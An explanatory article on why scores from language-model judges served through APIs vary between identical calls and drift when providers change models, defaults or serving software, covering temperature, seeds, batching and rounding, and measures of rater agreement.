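# Score variance and silent drift in judge models served through an API

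## What is an API-served judge, and in what ways can its scores move?

A judge model, or judge, is a large language model that grades the output of another AI system. It receives a question, the system's answer and grading instructions, and it returns a score, a ranking or a pass/fail verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave an early systematic account of the practice, which is still called "LLM-as-a-judge". They wanted model judges because chat assistants write open-ended answers that no simple program can check, and human graders are slow and expensive. GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

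Many users access a judge model through an API (application programming interface). Their program sends text to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its computers and sends text back. Users don't need the hardware to run the judge, but the provider owns and maintains it. The judge's scores can change while the graded work stays the same, either because identical calls return different scores or because the provider has changed the model or the software around it.

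A hypothetical online shop uses a chatbot for customer support. A customer asks whether the shop accepts returns of opened headphones, and the chatbot answers yes, within 30 days of delivery. The shop's program sends the question and answer to a judge along with a rubric, the written grading standard. The rubric sets a scale of 0 to 100 points, with a large deduction for contradicting the returns policy and a small one for leaving out something the customer needs. The judge returns 74, with a note that the answer is right but omits who pays the postage. The program stores this as 0.74 and averages it with the week's other scores. The weekly mean stays near 0.86 for months, then falls to 0.78, although nobody has changed the product.

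Real judge calls look much like the example in OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a feature that OpenAI is now withdrawing. The example prompt asks for 1 if the answer matches a reference exactly, 0.5 if the meaning is somewhat similar and 0 otherwise. The request also names the model (o4-mini-2025-04-16), the permitted range and a pass mark of 0.5. According to the documentation, a reply without a number counts as 0, which can lower an average score.

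### Grading one answer or comparing two

The shop's judge scores one answer at a time. Zheng and colleagues called this single-answer grading; most later work calls it pointwise scoring. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. The number of comparisons grows quickly if every pair is compared, from 45 for 10 systems to 4,950 for 100. Pointwise scoring avoids this growth and suits jobs that need an absolute grade, such as the rubric-based marking of mathematics in *RealMath-Eval* (2026). It is also harder for the judge, which has to apply a whole scale consistently. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changed.

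In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that when a panel of judges scored systems pointwise from 0 to 5, the judges disagreed substantially about which systems deserved higher marks. In pairwise comparisons, the variance from that disagreement fell to around a hundredth of the variance between systems, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. Running each pair in both orders removes most of this effect. Order can also affect pointwise scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges favored score options at particular positions in the rubric's list, some the first and some the last, so the effect of a rubric's layout can depend on the judge.

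### What the user controls

The user of an API chooses a model name, a prompt and some settings, the best known of which is temperature. A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. At temperature 0, the software should always pick the most likely token. But identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, according to the same glossary. This happens mostly because of how providers run their machines.

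Users have also been losing control over temperature. OpenAI's graders do not accept temperature changes on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026, the temperature setting can make a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 fail, so code written for Haiku 4.5 can break. A team that pinned its judge at temperature 0 may be unable to do the same with the judge's successor.

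The model name in an API request can be a snapshot's identifier or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed release of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. But claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, even though it has no date. OpenAI also uses aliases, and its *Changelog* announced in July 2026 that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. Users therefore cannot tell an alias from a snapshot by the name alone. The difference matters because, according to OpenAI's *API Overview*, users should expect model behavior to change between snapshots.

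The user controls neither the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, nor the serving stack, which is everything between the request and those weights, including routing, batching, numerical precision, filters and the code that picks tokens. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but reserves the right to change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and says that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. For example, on November 3, 2026 Anthropic listed a text watermark, a mark of AI origin that readers cannot notice, for three models already on the market, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical impact on quality or content, and it may well not affect judge scores, but it still changed something about the output while the model name stayed the same. Anthropic announced this change,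 whereas a silent change is one the user never hears about.

A gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers, can make a judge look more consistent than it is. Anand sent repeated grading calls through one and found that 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as byte-identical copies, because the gateway had stored the first reply and was returning it again. In the same study, some reasoning judges returned nothing because the limit on reply length left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it.

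### A model of a single score

A simple equation keeps these influences apart. Write the score that judge version $v$ gives to item $i$ on run $r$ as

$$y_{vir} = q_i + s_v + c_{vi} + e_{vir}$$

$q_i$ is the quality of the output, for example the score a careful human panel would give it under the same rubric. The severity $s_v$ is the average difference between the judge version's scores and that reference, and it is negative for a harsh judge. $c_{vi}$ is this version's particular reaction to this item, after subtracting the average severity. For example, the version might take a few points off for a short answer or add a few for a confident tone. $e_{vir}$ is the noise of the run, which differs from call to call and averages to zero.

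Suppose a human panel would give the headphones answer 85. The shop's judge generally scores 6 points too low, and it takes off another 4 because this answer is short. On the first call the noise is −1, so the judge returns 74. A second call might return 77. The average over many calls approaches 75 rather than 85, because averaging cancels the noise but not the other two errors.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) estimates how large such terms are in one real setting. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, at temperature 0.7.

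| Part of the score | Share of variance in Sunkavalli | Do repeated calls shrink it? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays ($q$) | 56.7% | No |
| Severity of the judge ($s$) | 16.7% | No |
| Judge's reaction to the essay ($c$) | 14.3% | No |
| Noise of the run ($e$) | 7.8% | Yes |

The essay topics account for the remaining 4.5%. The severity figure measures the spread among twelve different models, so it doesn't estimate how much two versions of one model differ. The first row makes the judges look better than they are, because it captures everything the twelve had in common, including any mistakes they all made. Each judge's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56. Repeated scoring can shrink only the smallest of the four parts, so, as Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate."

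Grading more items helps with a different part of the problem. Item-specific reactions partly cancel over many items, while severity stays. When the same judge grades two systems, its severity drops out of the difference between them, which is why a harsh judge can still rank well. What may not drop out is a reaction to one system's style that recurs on every item. Anand's formula for the error variance in comparing systems, put into simpler letters, makes this visible:

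$$\text{error variance} = \frac{A}{I} + \frac{B}{J} + \frac{C}{IJ} + \frac{D}{IJR}$$

with $I$ items, $J$ judges and $R$ runs. The letters on top are variances. $A$ reflects systems being better at some items than others. $B$ reflects judges that favor particular systems across the board, and only the number of judges appears beneath it. $C$ covers a judge's reaction to one system's answer on one item, and $D$ is run noise. A user with a single judge can add items and runs indefinitely and leave the term with $B$ exactly where it was.

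Run-to-run variance is the spread of $e$, seen when the same judge gives the same output different scores even though the user has changed nothing. Judge drift is a lasting change in how the judge scores, caused by a change in the model, its serving stack or its prompt. In the equation, drift usually means a new $s$, a new set of $c$ values or both. If the noise on the headphones answer has a standard deviation of 4 points, the mean of 16 independent calls has a standard deviation of 4/√16, or 1 point. If the provider then replaces the judge with a version 8 points harsher, the mean of 16 calls drops from about 75 to about 67. Averaging makes this drop easier to see but doesn't remove it.

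A judge can drift without its mean score changing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three things that can change with a new judge version: the origin of the scale, the order in which the judge places items, and its resolution, meaning its ability to tell items apart. A change in origin is a change in severity. A change in order is a change in the reactions $c$, and it can alter which answers pass and fail while leaving the average the same. Lost resolution fits the equation awkwardly, because a judge that gives everything the same score has reactions that exactly cancel the differences in quality. An unchanged mean of 0.86 would therefore have been weak evidence that the shop's judge had stayed the same.

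### The fall from 0.86 to 0.78

The shop's team has one number that went down. At least seven explanations fit it:

- The sample was small, and chance in the choice of answers or in the judge's runs pulled the mean down.
- Customers asked harder questions that week, and the chatbot's answers really were worse.
- The chatbot got worse on the old questions too. It may itself run on a model behind an API, which can change without anyone at the shop touching it.
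- The judge's name is an alias, and the provider pointed it to a new snapshot.
- The snapshot is the same, but the provider updated the serving stack.
- A colleague edited the grading prompt, or a software update changed a default setting.
- Some of the judge's replies came back empty and the program counted them as 0. If the other replies still average 0.86, about one empty reply in eleven is enough.

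A team that wrongly blames the product for a change in scores may roll back a healthy release, and a team that wrongly dismisses the alarm as "just the judge" may ship a real regression (Li, 2026, *Who Drifted*). The weekly mean cannot show whether the product or the judge changed, because it combines the quality of the answers with everything the judge contributes.

The harder-questions explanation raises a problem of terminology, because "judge drift" has two meanings. Li uses it for a change in the judge. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it for a fixed judge that loses agreement with people because the stream of cases has changed. In the equation, the judge stays the same, but its reactions to the new items no longer average to zero. This is a problem for a live product. The recommendation service in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation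 Explanations* (2026) has people review about 300 explanations a week, with extra weight on new catalog titles, partly because agreement between the judge and humans may not last as the catalog and its users change. Fixing this problem requires a different repair from fixing a change in the judge. Kleinkop and colleagues restore agreement by rewriting the judge's prompt, which is itself a cause of judge drift in Li's sense. From here on, "judge drift" means a change in the judge.

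The importance of these changes depends on what the scores are used to decide. Anand observes that a leaderboard may count a method as better for scoring 7.4 when its rival scored 7.2. If the judge changed between the two gradings, a shift in severity alone can produce that gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a judge to rate replies from 1 to 7 in safety tests that cover human oversight and harmful requests. Where such a rating decides whether a model may be released, a milder judge can pass a model that the previous judge would have failed. In product monitoring, the shop's problem recurs every week. In best-of-N selection, the subject of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a system writes several answers to one question and uses the one the judge scores highest. Severity is harmless there because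 it affects every candidate equally, but the judge's item-specific reactions can cause a worse answer to be chosen. Training is the most exposed use because a model trained on a judge's scores learns whatever the judge rewards, so a change in the judge partway through changes what the model is being trained to do.

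## Why does the same judge score the same answer differently?

A judge's score is one or a few tokens that the provider's software picks using the model's probabilities. Suppose the shop's judge uses a scale of 1 to 5 and replies with only the number. For the headphones answer, it gives "4" a probability of 55% and "3" a probability of 45%. If the software picks at random with those probabilities, about 55 out of 100 identical calls return a 4 and the rest return a 3. Any two calls disagree with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%.

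### How temperature changes the odds

Engineers call this random draw sampling. Temperature reshapes the odds before the draw happens. If token $k$ has probability $p_k$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. For the headphones answer, the formula gives:

| Temperature | Chance of a 4 | Chance that two calls disagree |
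|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 49.5% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 48.0% |
| 0.2 | 73.2% | 39.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 20.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 hardly helps here, because the judge gives the two scores nearly equal probability. If it had put 90% on "4" and 10% on "3", the same change would have cut disagreement between two runs from 18% to 2.4%. Borderline answers therefore still get noisy scores at a low but nonzero temperature, even though clear cases become more consistent.

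At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips random sampling and takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Another setting, top-k, keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. A top-k of 1 also selects the most probable token, according to Firebase, Google's platform for app developers.

Greedy decoding makes the score steadier but not more accurate. Over many draws at temperature 1, the headphones answer averages 3.55, while at temperature 0 it gets a 4 every time. Lowering a judge's temperature can therefore change the average score as well as the spread, although over many items the increases and decreases partly cancel.

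*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured how temperature affected a judge that rated sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The judge rated each of 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The ordering of the replies was much more stable than their individual scores, and the mean scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the true levels at every temperature. However, the replies came from three widely spaced levels of sycophancy, which made them easier to rank.

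### When nobody sets the temperature

Many judges sample at random because the programs that call them leave the sampling settings at their defaults. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a judge for pass/fail verdicts. The program calls the judge without setting a temperature or a seed (a number meant to make the random draws repeatable), so the provider silently applies its default temperature of 1.0.

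Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations, using seven items near the line between pass and fail. With the default settings, disagreement on a single item reached about 50% over 20 identical runs, which is close to the maximum possible for a pass/fail verdict. Temperature 0 reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. Even when Tamba forced greedy decoding with a top-k of 1, the verdicts on one or two of the seven items still varied between runs.

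The seven items were borderline cases, where verdicts were most likely to flip, so they can't be used to estimate how often verdicts flip on ordinary items. Still, a single run of a safety evaluation doesn't show which verdicts might change if it were repeated. Tamba recommends that evaluation programs report how often the judge disagrees with itself alongside the scores.

Leaving the temperature unset is common enough that Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, included it in a catalog of nine poor coding practices. They searched 692 open-source projects that use language models and found at least one of the nine in 73.5% of them. (That figure covers the whole catalog, which also includes failing to pin a model version, so the share with an unset temperature is lower or at most equal.)

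If a user leaves a parameter unset, its value also changes whenever the provider changes the default. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company changed the default top_p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models in 2025. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to the chosen value, then discards the rest. The change would not affect a judge's choice between two scores with probabilities of 55% and 45%, but it would remove some very unlikely replies, such as a stray "1". Anthropic announced the change and explained how to reverse it, but *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study that deliberately ran its models on their default settings, warns that providers may not disclose those defaults and may change them without notice.

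### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

Random sampling can't explain Tamba's result with a top-k of 1, because that setting leaves only one candidate token. The model must have ranked the tokens differently on different calls, most likely because of rounding.

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The rounding this requires can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of floating-point additions for each token, so changing their order can change the resulting probabilities very slightly.

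Parallel hardware is a common explanation for why the order of additions would change between two identical calls. A graphics processor (GPU) splits work among many cores, and if the cores finish in a different order each time, the additions might happen in a different order too. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference presentation by da Silveira, Olivera and colleagues, lists parallel execution among the root causes, along with floating-point arithmetic and batching.

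In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines argues that parallel execution does not explain why a model gives different outputs for the same input. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, even though the cores all work at once. He notes that the calculations a model runs to produce a token typically include no step where the order in which cores finish affects the result.

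To use its hardware efficiently, a provider processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of that batch can affect the results. The small GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, divide the additions differently depending on how much work there is. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole row. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split a row among several cores and combine their partial sums at the end. This changes the order of addition, which can change the rounding. The same row of a matrix can therefore get different results when the GPU multiplies it alone and when it multiplies it as part of a batch of 2,048.

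The server would return the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again. Users can't arrange that, because the batch depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines considers this varying load the main reason nearly all model APIs give different replies to identical requests. How a server splits a long request can also affect the results. Some software processes the stored part of a prompt separately from the new part, which changes the order of addition in the attention step, where the model combines information from earlier tokens. Storing the opening of a judge prompt saves work when it contains a long, reused rubric.

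These rounding differences usually don't change the score. They might move the judge's probability for "4" from 55% to 54.99%, and at temperature 0 it would still return a 4 every time. But if the judge puts 50.001% on "4" and 49.999% on "3", the same change makes "3" more likely, and the score drops by a full point.

Other judges also flip occasionally at temperature 0. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), identical runs agreed 93% to 97% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found fewer flips at temperature 0 than at higher temperatures, but still some, and attributed them to floating-point and batching effects without testing those effects separately. But in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a Gemini Flash-Lite model graded 1,687 exam answers five times at temperature 0, and no score changed.

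### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines tested the batch explanation. They gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. They got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and the replies split further after that. The company then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. Since this change removed all the variation, it is strong evidence for the batch explanation, at least for this model and software.

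In the same experiment, mixture-of-experts routing did not add any randomness of its own. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-235B-A22B is such a model, and its replies became identical once the arithmetic was fixed. Routing is a rival explanation for the variance because each expert may take only a limited number of tokens from a batch. If other users' tokens fill some experts, a judge's prompt might pass through different ones.

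Expert routing could still make rounding errors worse. If two experts are nearly tied for a token, a rounding error could send the token to the other expert and change the calculation by much more than the error itself. It's also possible that some providers' servers limit how many tokens each expert can take, so that tokens compete for places. The Qwen experiment can't rule that out for GPT or Claude models, because outsiders can't inspect their serving software. For now, expert routing is a plausible extra cause of variance in some closed judges, but it isn't needed to explain the best-documented case.

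Rounding shouldn't be blamed for every discrepancy either. A user of vLLM, a popular program for running models, reported in the forum thread *Two different runs give different answers* that accuracy was 0.823 in one run and 0.236 in the other, both at temperature 0. An automated reply attributed the gap to batching, hardware and precision. That is hard to believe, because rounding changes which option wins when two are nearly tied, and a drop of that size would require well over half of the answers to go from right to wrong. A mistake in the setup seems far more likely.

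### Reasoning before the score

Many judges write an explanation before the score, which gives them more chances to vary than a judge that returns only a number, because each token of the explanation can come out differently. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand probability of doing so, a one-token reply would differ in 0.1% of calls and a 500-token reply in about 39%. This is only an illustration, since the probability varies between real tokens. Microsoft's *reproducible output* guide for its Azure service also warns that requests that allow longer replies generally give less repeatable ones, even with a fixed seed.

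Each token the model generates depends on the tokens before it, so a single different token can change everything that follows. The shop's judge might begin its explanation with "The answer is correct" on one call and "The answer is incomplete" on another. After the second opening, it is likely to focus on the missing postage information and give a lower score. Most differences matter less than this one. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both accurate, so there is no reason for a judge to grade them differently.

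Reasoning also changes where the uncertainty appears. Suppose the judge calls the missing postage information serious in 45% of runs and then always gives a 3, and calls it minor in the other 55% and then always gives a 4. The scores split 55/45, as they did for the judge that replied with only a number, but here the explanation determines the score. Some APIs can return the probabilities of the tokens in a reply. A user who looked at the probability of the score would see near certainty on every call, because the uncertainty was in the explanation, several hundred tokens earlier.

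The same example shows why setting the temperature to 0 for only the final score would be useless for a reasoning judge. The whole explanation has to be generated at temperature 0 too, and even then rounding can lead to a different explanation.

### What the user can still set

Temperature 0 remains the obvious first step where a provider allows it, but newer models increasingly don't.

| Model | What happens to a request for temperature 0 |
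|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The API accepts it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Anthropic's API returns an error |
| GPT-4.1 | The API accepts it |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | The minimum is 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash | The API ignores it |

Anthropic began restricting sampling settings with Opus 4.7. According to Agentpedia's *API Migration* guide, Opus 4.8 inherited the restriction and returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values, as Anthropic implies when it notes that text from such requests may not carry its new watermark. OpenAI's rules also vary by model. The two GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading for student programming notebooks, had a minimum temperature of 1.

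For a judge, a service that silently ignores the temperature setting is riskier than one that returns an error, because users notice errors. The forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* records that when the code editor Cursor kept sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 through Amazon's Bedrock service, requests failed and users noticed at once. The gateway OpenRouter instead drops the sampling settings for Opus 4.7 and lets the request succeed. It does the same for Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A team could have temperature 0 written in its code and in the methods section of its paper while the judge samples at random.

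Google likewise ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and says that future generations will return an error instead. The Flash-Lite model in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* still obeyed the temperature setting, since its scores began to vary when the researchers raised it. A team that moved from that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could no longer use the setting that had made the grades repeatable.

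In *Beyond Unit Tests*, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each scored the notebooks of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1's scores matched across all five runs for 65.2% of the students, and GPT-5's for only 13.0%. The largest spread for any one student was 1 point with GPT-4.1 and 5 points with GPT-5. The study links this difference to temperature, which is reasonable, but the two models differ in many other ways, including how much they reason before answering, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of temperature.

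Google suggests replacing the old settings with a system instruction, a standing set of rules for the model. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* also recommends the thinking level, which controls how much the model reasons, and a response schema, which fixes the form of the reply. Neither a system instruction nor a schema turns off sampling, but clearer rules can make scores more consistent. If the shop's rubric stated that an answer without postage costs can never get more than 3, the judge might give "3" a 95% probability and rarely return another score. A schema does less, because a judge that must return a whole number from 1 to 5 can still return either 3 or 4.

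The amount of reasoning has become harder to control. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can set the model's effort level but cannot disable thinking, so a judge built on it always reasons before it scores. The default effort level is medium, while on Opus 5 it was high, so a program that never set the level drops from high to medium when it upgrades. Opus 5.5 also tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level. Anthropic advises users to set the level explicitly and test it again.

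### Seeds and fingerprints

Setting a seed is another way to reduce the randomness. Software that draws random tokens uses a sequence of numbers that only looks random, and the seed determines the sequence. Suppose the sequence supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the judge returns a 4 if the number is below 0.55 and a 3 otherwise. With the same seed, the number might be 0.31 on every call, so the judge would always return a 4, even if rounding moved the threshold to 0.5499. The score would change only if the number fell between 0.5499 and 0.55.

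A score that repeats under a fixed seed is still one random draw. Another seed could give the random number 0.72, and the judge would then return a 3 every time. Fixing the seed keeps the user from seeing the score vary, but the judge's probability is still split between scores.

No provider mentioned here guarantees that a seed will produce identical results. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference describes the setting as a beta feature and promises only a "best effort". Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* and Microsoft's guide make the same reservation. OpenAI may also be dropping the setting, since developers in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that the company now marks it as deprecated. A seed can still help with a judge that returns one token, as the example with 0.31 shows. But one developer in the thread calls seeds pointless on the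 grounds that the model's probabilities differ on every run, and this is a fair warning about long replies, where one changed token can alter everything that follows.

According to OpenAI's 2023 guide *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, the company's API can also return a system_fingerprint, a code that identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration that produced the reply. The fingerprint changes when the user alters the request settings or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which the company said might happen a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, replies should usually be identical.

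The fingerprint is therefore more useful as a record than as a control. A team that stores it with every score can see that something in the setup changed between one week and another, but not what changed or whether it affected the judge. A matching fingerprint also doesn't mean that the batches matched, because batch size can vary from one second to the next without an update.

### Kernels that ignore the size of the batch

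The software fix that made all 1,000 Feynman replies identical is available. It uses replacement kernels that Thinking Machines calls batch-invariant. These kernels always add the numbers for a given request in the same order, even when a different order would be faster for the current batch.

The simplest method for matrix multiplication is to divide the work the same way for every batch. In the company's test, this ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Attention is harder, because the number of earlier tokens grows as the reply gets longer. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, or into a different number of pieces when the server is busier. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always form three full pieces and one of 232, however many other requests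 are waiting.

Thinking Machines measured the overall slowdown by running 1,000 requests for replies of about 100 tokens on a single GPU, using a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The standard software took 26 seconds. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after the company improved its attention kernel, which is still about 60% longer than the standard software. The company had not put much effort into optimizing it, so a polished version may be faster. But even a much smaller slowdown would noticeably raise the hardware bill of a provider serving millions of users.

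Users of a closed judge depend on the provider to install batch-invariant kernels, because the kernels run on the provider's machines and request settings can't change them. The temperature and seed settings only affect how the software picks a token after the kernels have finished. A team that runs an open-weight judge on its own servers can install batch-invariant kernels itself and accept the delay.

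Batch invariance makes results independent of the other requests in the batch, but not of the hardware or software version. A new GPU or an updated library may add the same numbers in a different order. Identical calls would therefore agree while the hardware and software stay the same, but a call made after an upgrade could return a different score.

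## How large is the variation between runs?

Even at temperature 0, measured run-to-run variance ranges from almost none to about a fifth of verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a flip rate of 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 over ten runs on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge compares pairs of answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was rerun on a later version of the benchmark, the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. The judges alone may not explain the gap, because the answers they compared also differed and researchers don't all count changes the same way.

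### Four measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of answers that get the same score on every run. A flip rate measures how often scores change, and the table below uses the share of runs whose score differs from the answer's most common score. The standard deviation per item measures how far an answer's scores spread around their mean, and researchers usually average it over all answers.

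Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two scores of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set. Alpha is 1 when the judge gives the same answer the same score every time, and 0 when two scores of the same answer are, on average, no closer than two scores picked at random. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.8.

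Suppose three judges each score the same five answers from 1 to 5, three times:

| | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Answer 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Answer 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Answer 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Answer 5 | 5, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 1 |
| Exact agreement | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Flip rate | 6.7% | 20% | 6.7% |
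| Mean standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Judge Y repeats its scores least often but has the highest alpha, because its scores change little between runs compared with the differences between answers. Judge X has an alpha of zero because it gives nearly everything a 5, so its agreement with itself is no better than chance. Judge Z matches Judge X on exact agreement and flip rate, but its one change is a drop from 5 to 1. If the pass mark were 3, only Judge Z would change a verdict.

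The flip rate also has no standard formula. For Judge Y, 20% of runs differ from the most common score, 40% of pairs of runs disagree, and 60% of answers change score at least once. A paper could truthfully report any of these figures as the flip rate.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) prefer alpha to plain agreement because plain agreement can be high by chance. If two raters each give the same label to 95% of cases, they will agree about 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

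### How often single verdicts change

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each. They used open-weight models on local hardware, so no provider could change anything between runs, and most of the variation presumably came from random sampling. In one task, SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. In another, MT-Bench, it picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie.

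| Judge | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three, gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The alpha between different human raters on these conversations was 0.48, so two of the judges were slightly more consistent across runs than people were with each other. This comparison favors the judges, because one person rating the same conversation twice would probably be more consistent than two different people. The benchmark has no repeat human ratings to test this.

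*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested OpenAI's API with many more repetitions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question, at temperature 1. The study defines a question's flip rate as

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

where the $n$ values count how often each verdict came up in $N$ runs. This is the share of runs that did not return the most common verdict, and it averaged 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because many questions were almost perfectly stable while eight of the 29 exceeded 20% for each judge. One question reached 56%, which is possible only because a tie counts as a third verdict.

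The study's estimate that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun is probably too low. If a judge prefers answer A in 80% of runs, its flip rate is 20%, but two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. For an average flip rate of 13.6%, the chance that a second run disagrees with the first is between about 14% and 24%, depending on how the flips are spread over the questions.

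At temperature 0, with ten runs per question, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rounding may not explain all the remaining flips. The main experiment shuffled which answer came first, and if the temperature-0 runs did too, a judge that favors the first answer would change its verdict whenever the order changed. One question still had a flip rate of 50% with GPT-4.1-mini, about what a judge that always picked the first answer would produce.

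The two judges also scored each answer on its own, on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated scores of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. If each answer is scored only once and one gets an 8 and the other a 9, the difference is therefore weak evidence that one answer is better.

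Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, used real questions and answers from a company chatbot that looks up internal documents before it replies. Five judges scored each answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, with ten runs at temperature 1 and ten at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature helped some judges much more than others:

| Judge | Effect of temperature 0 on the spread of scores |
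|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fell almost to zero |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Fell clearly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Barely fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Barely fell, and rose for completeness |

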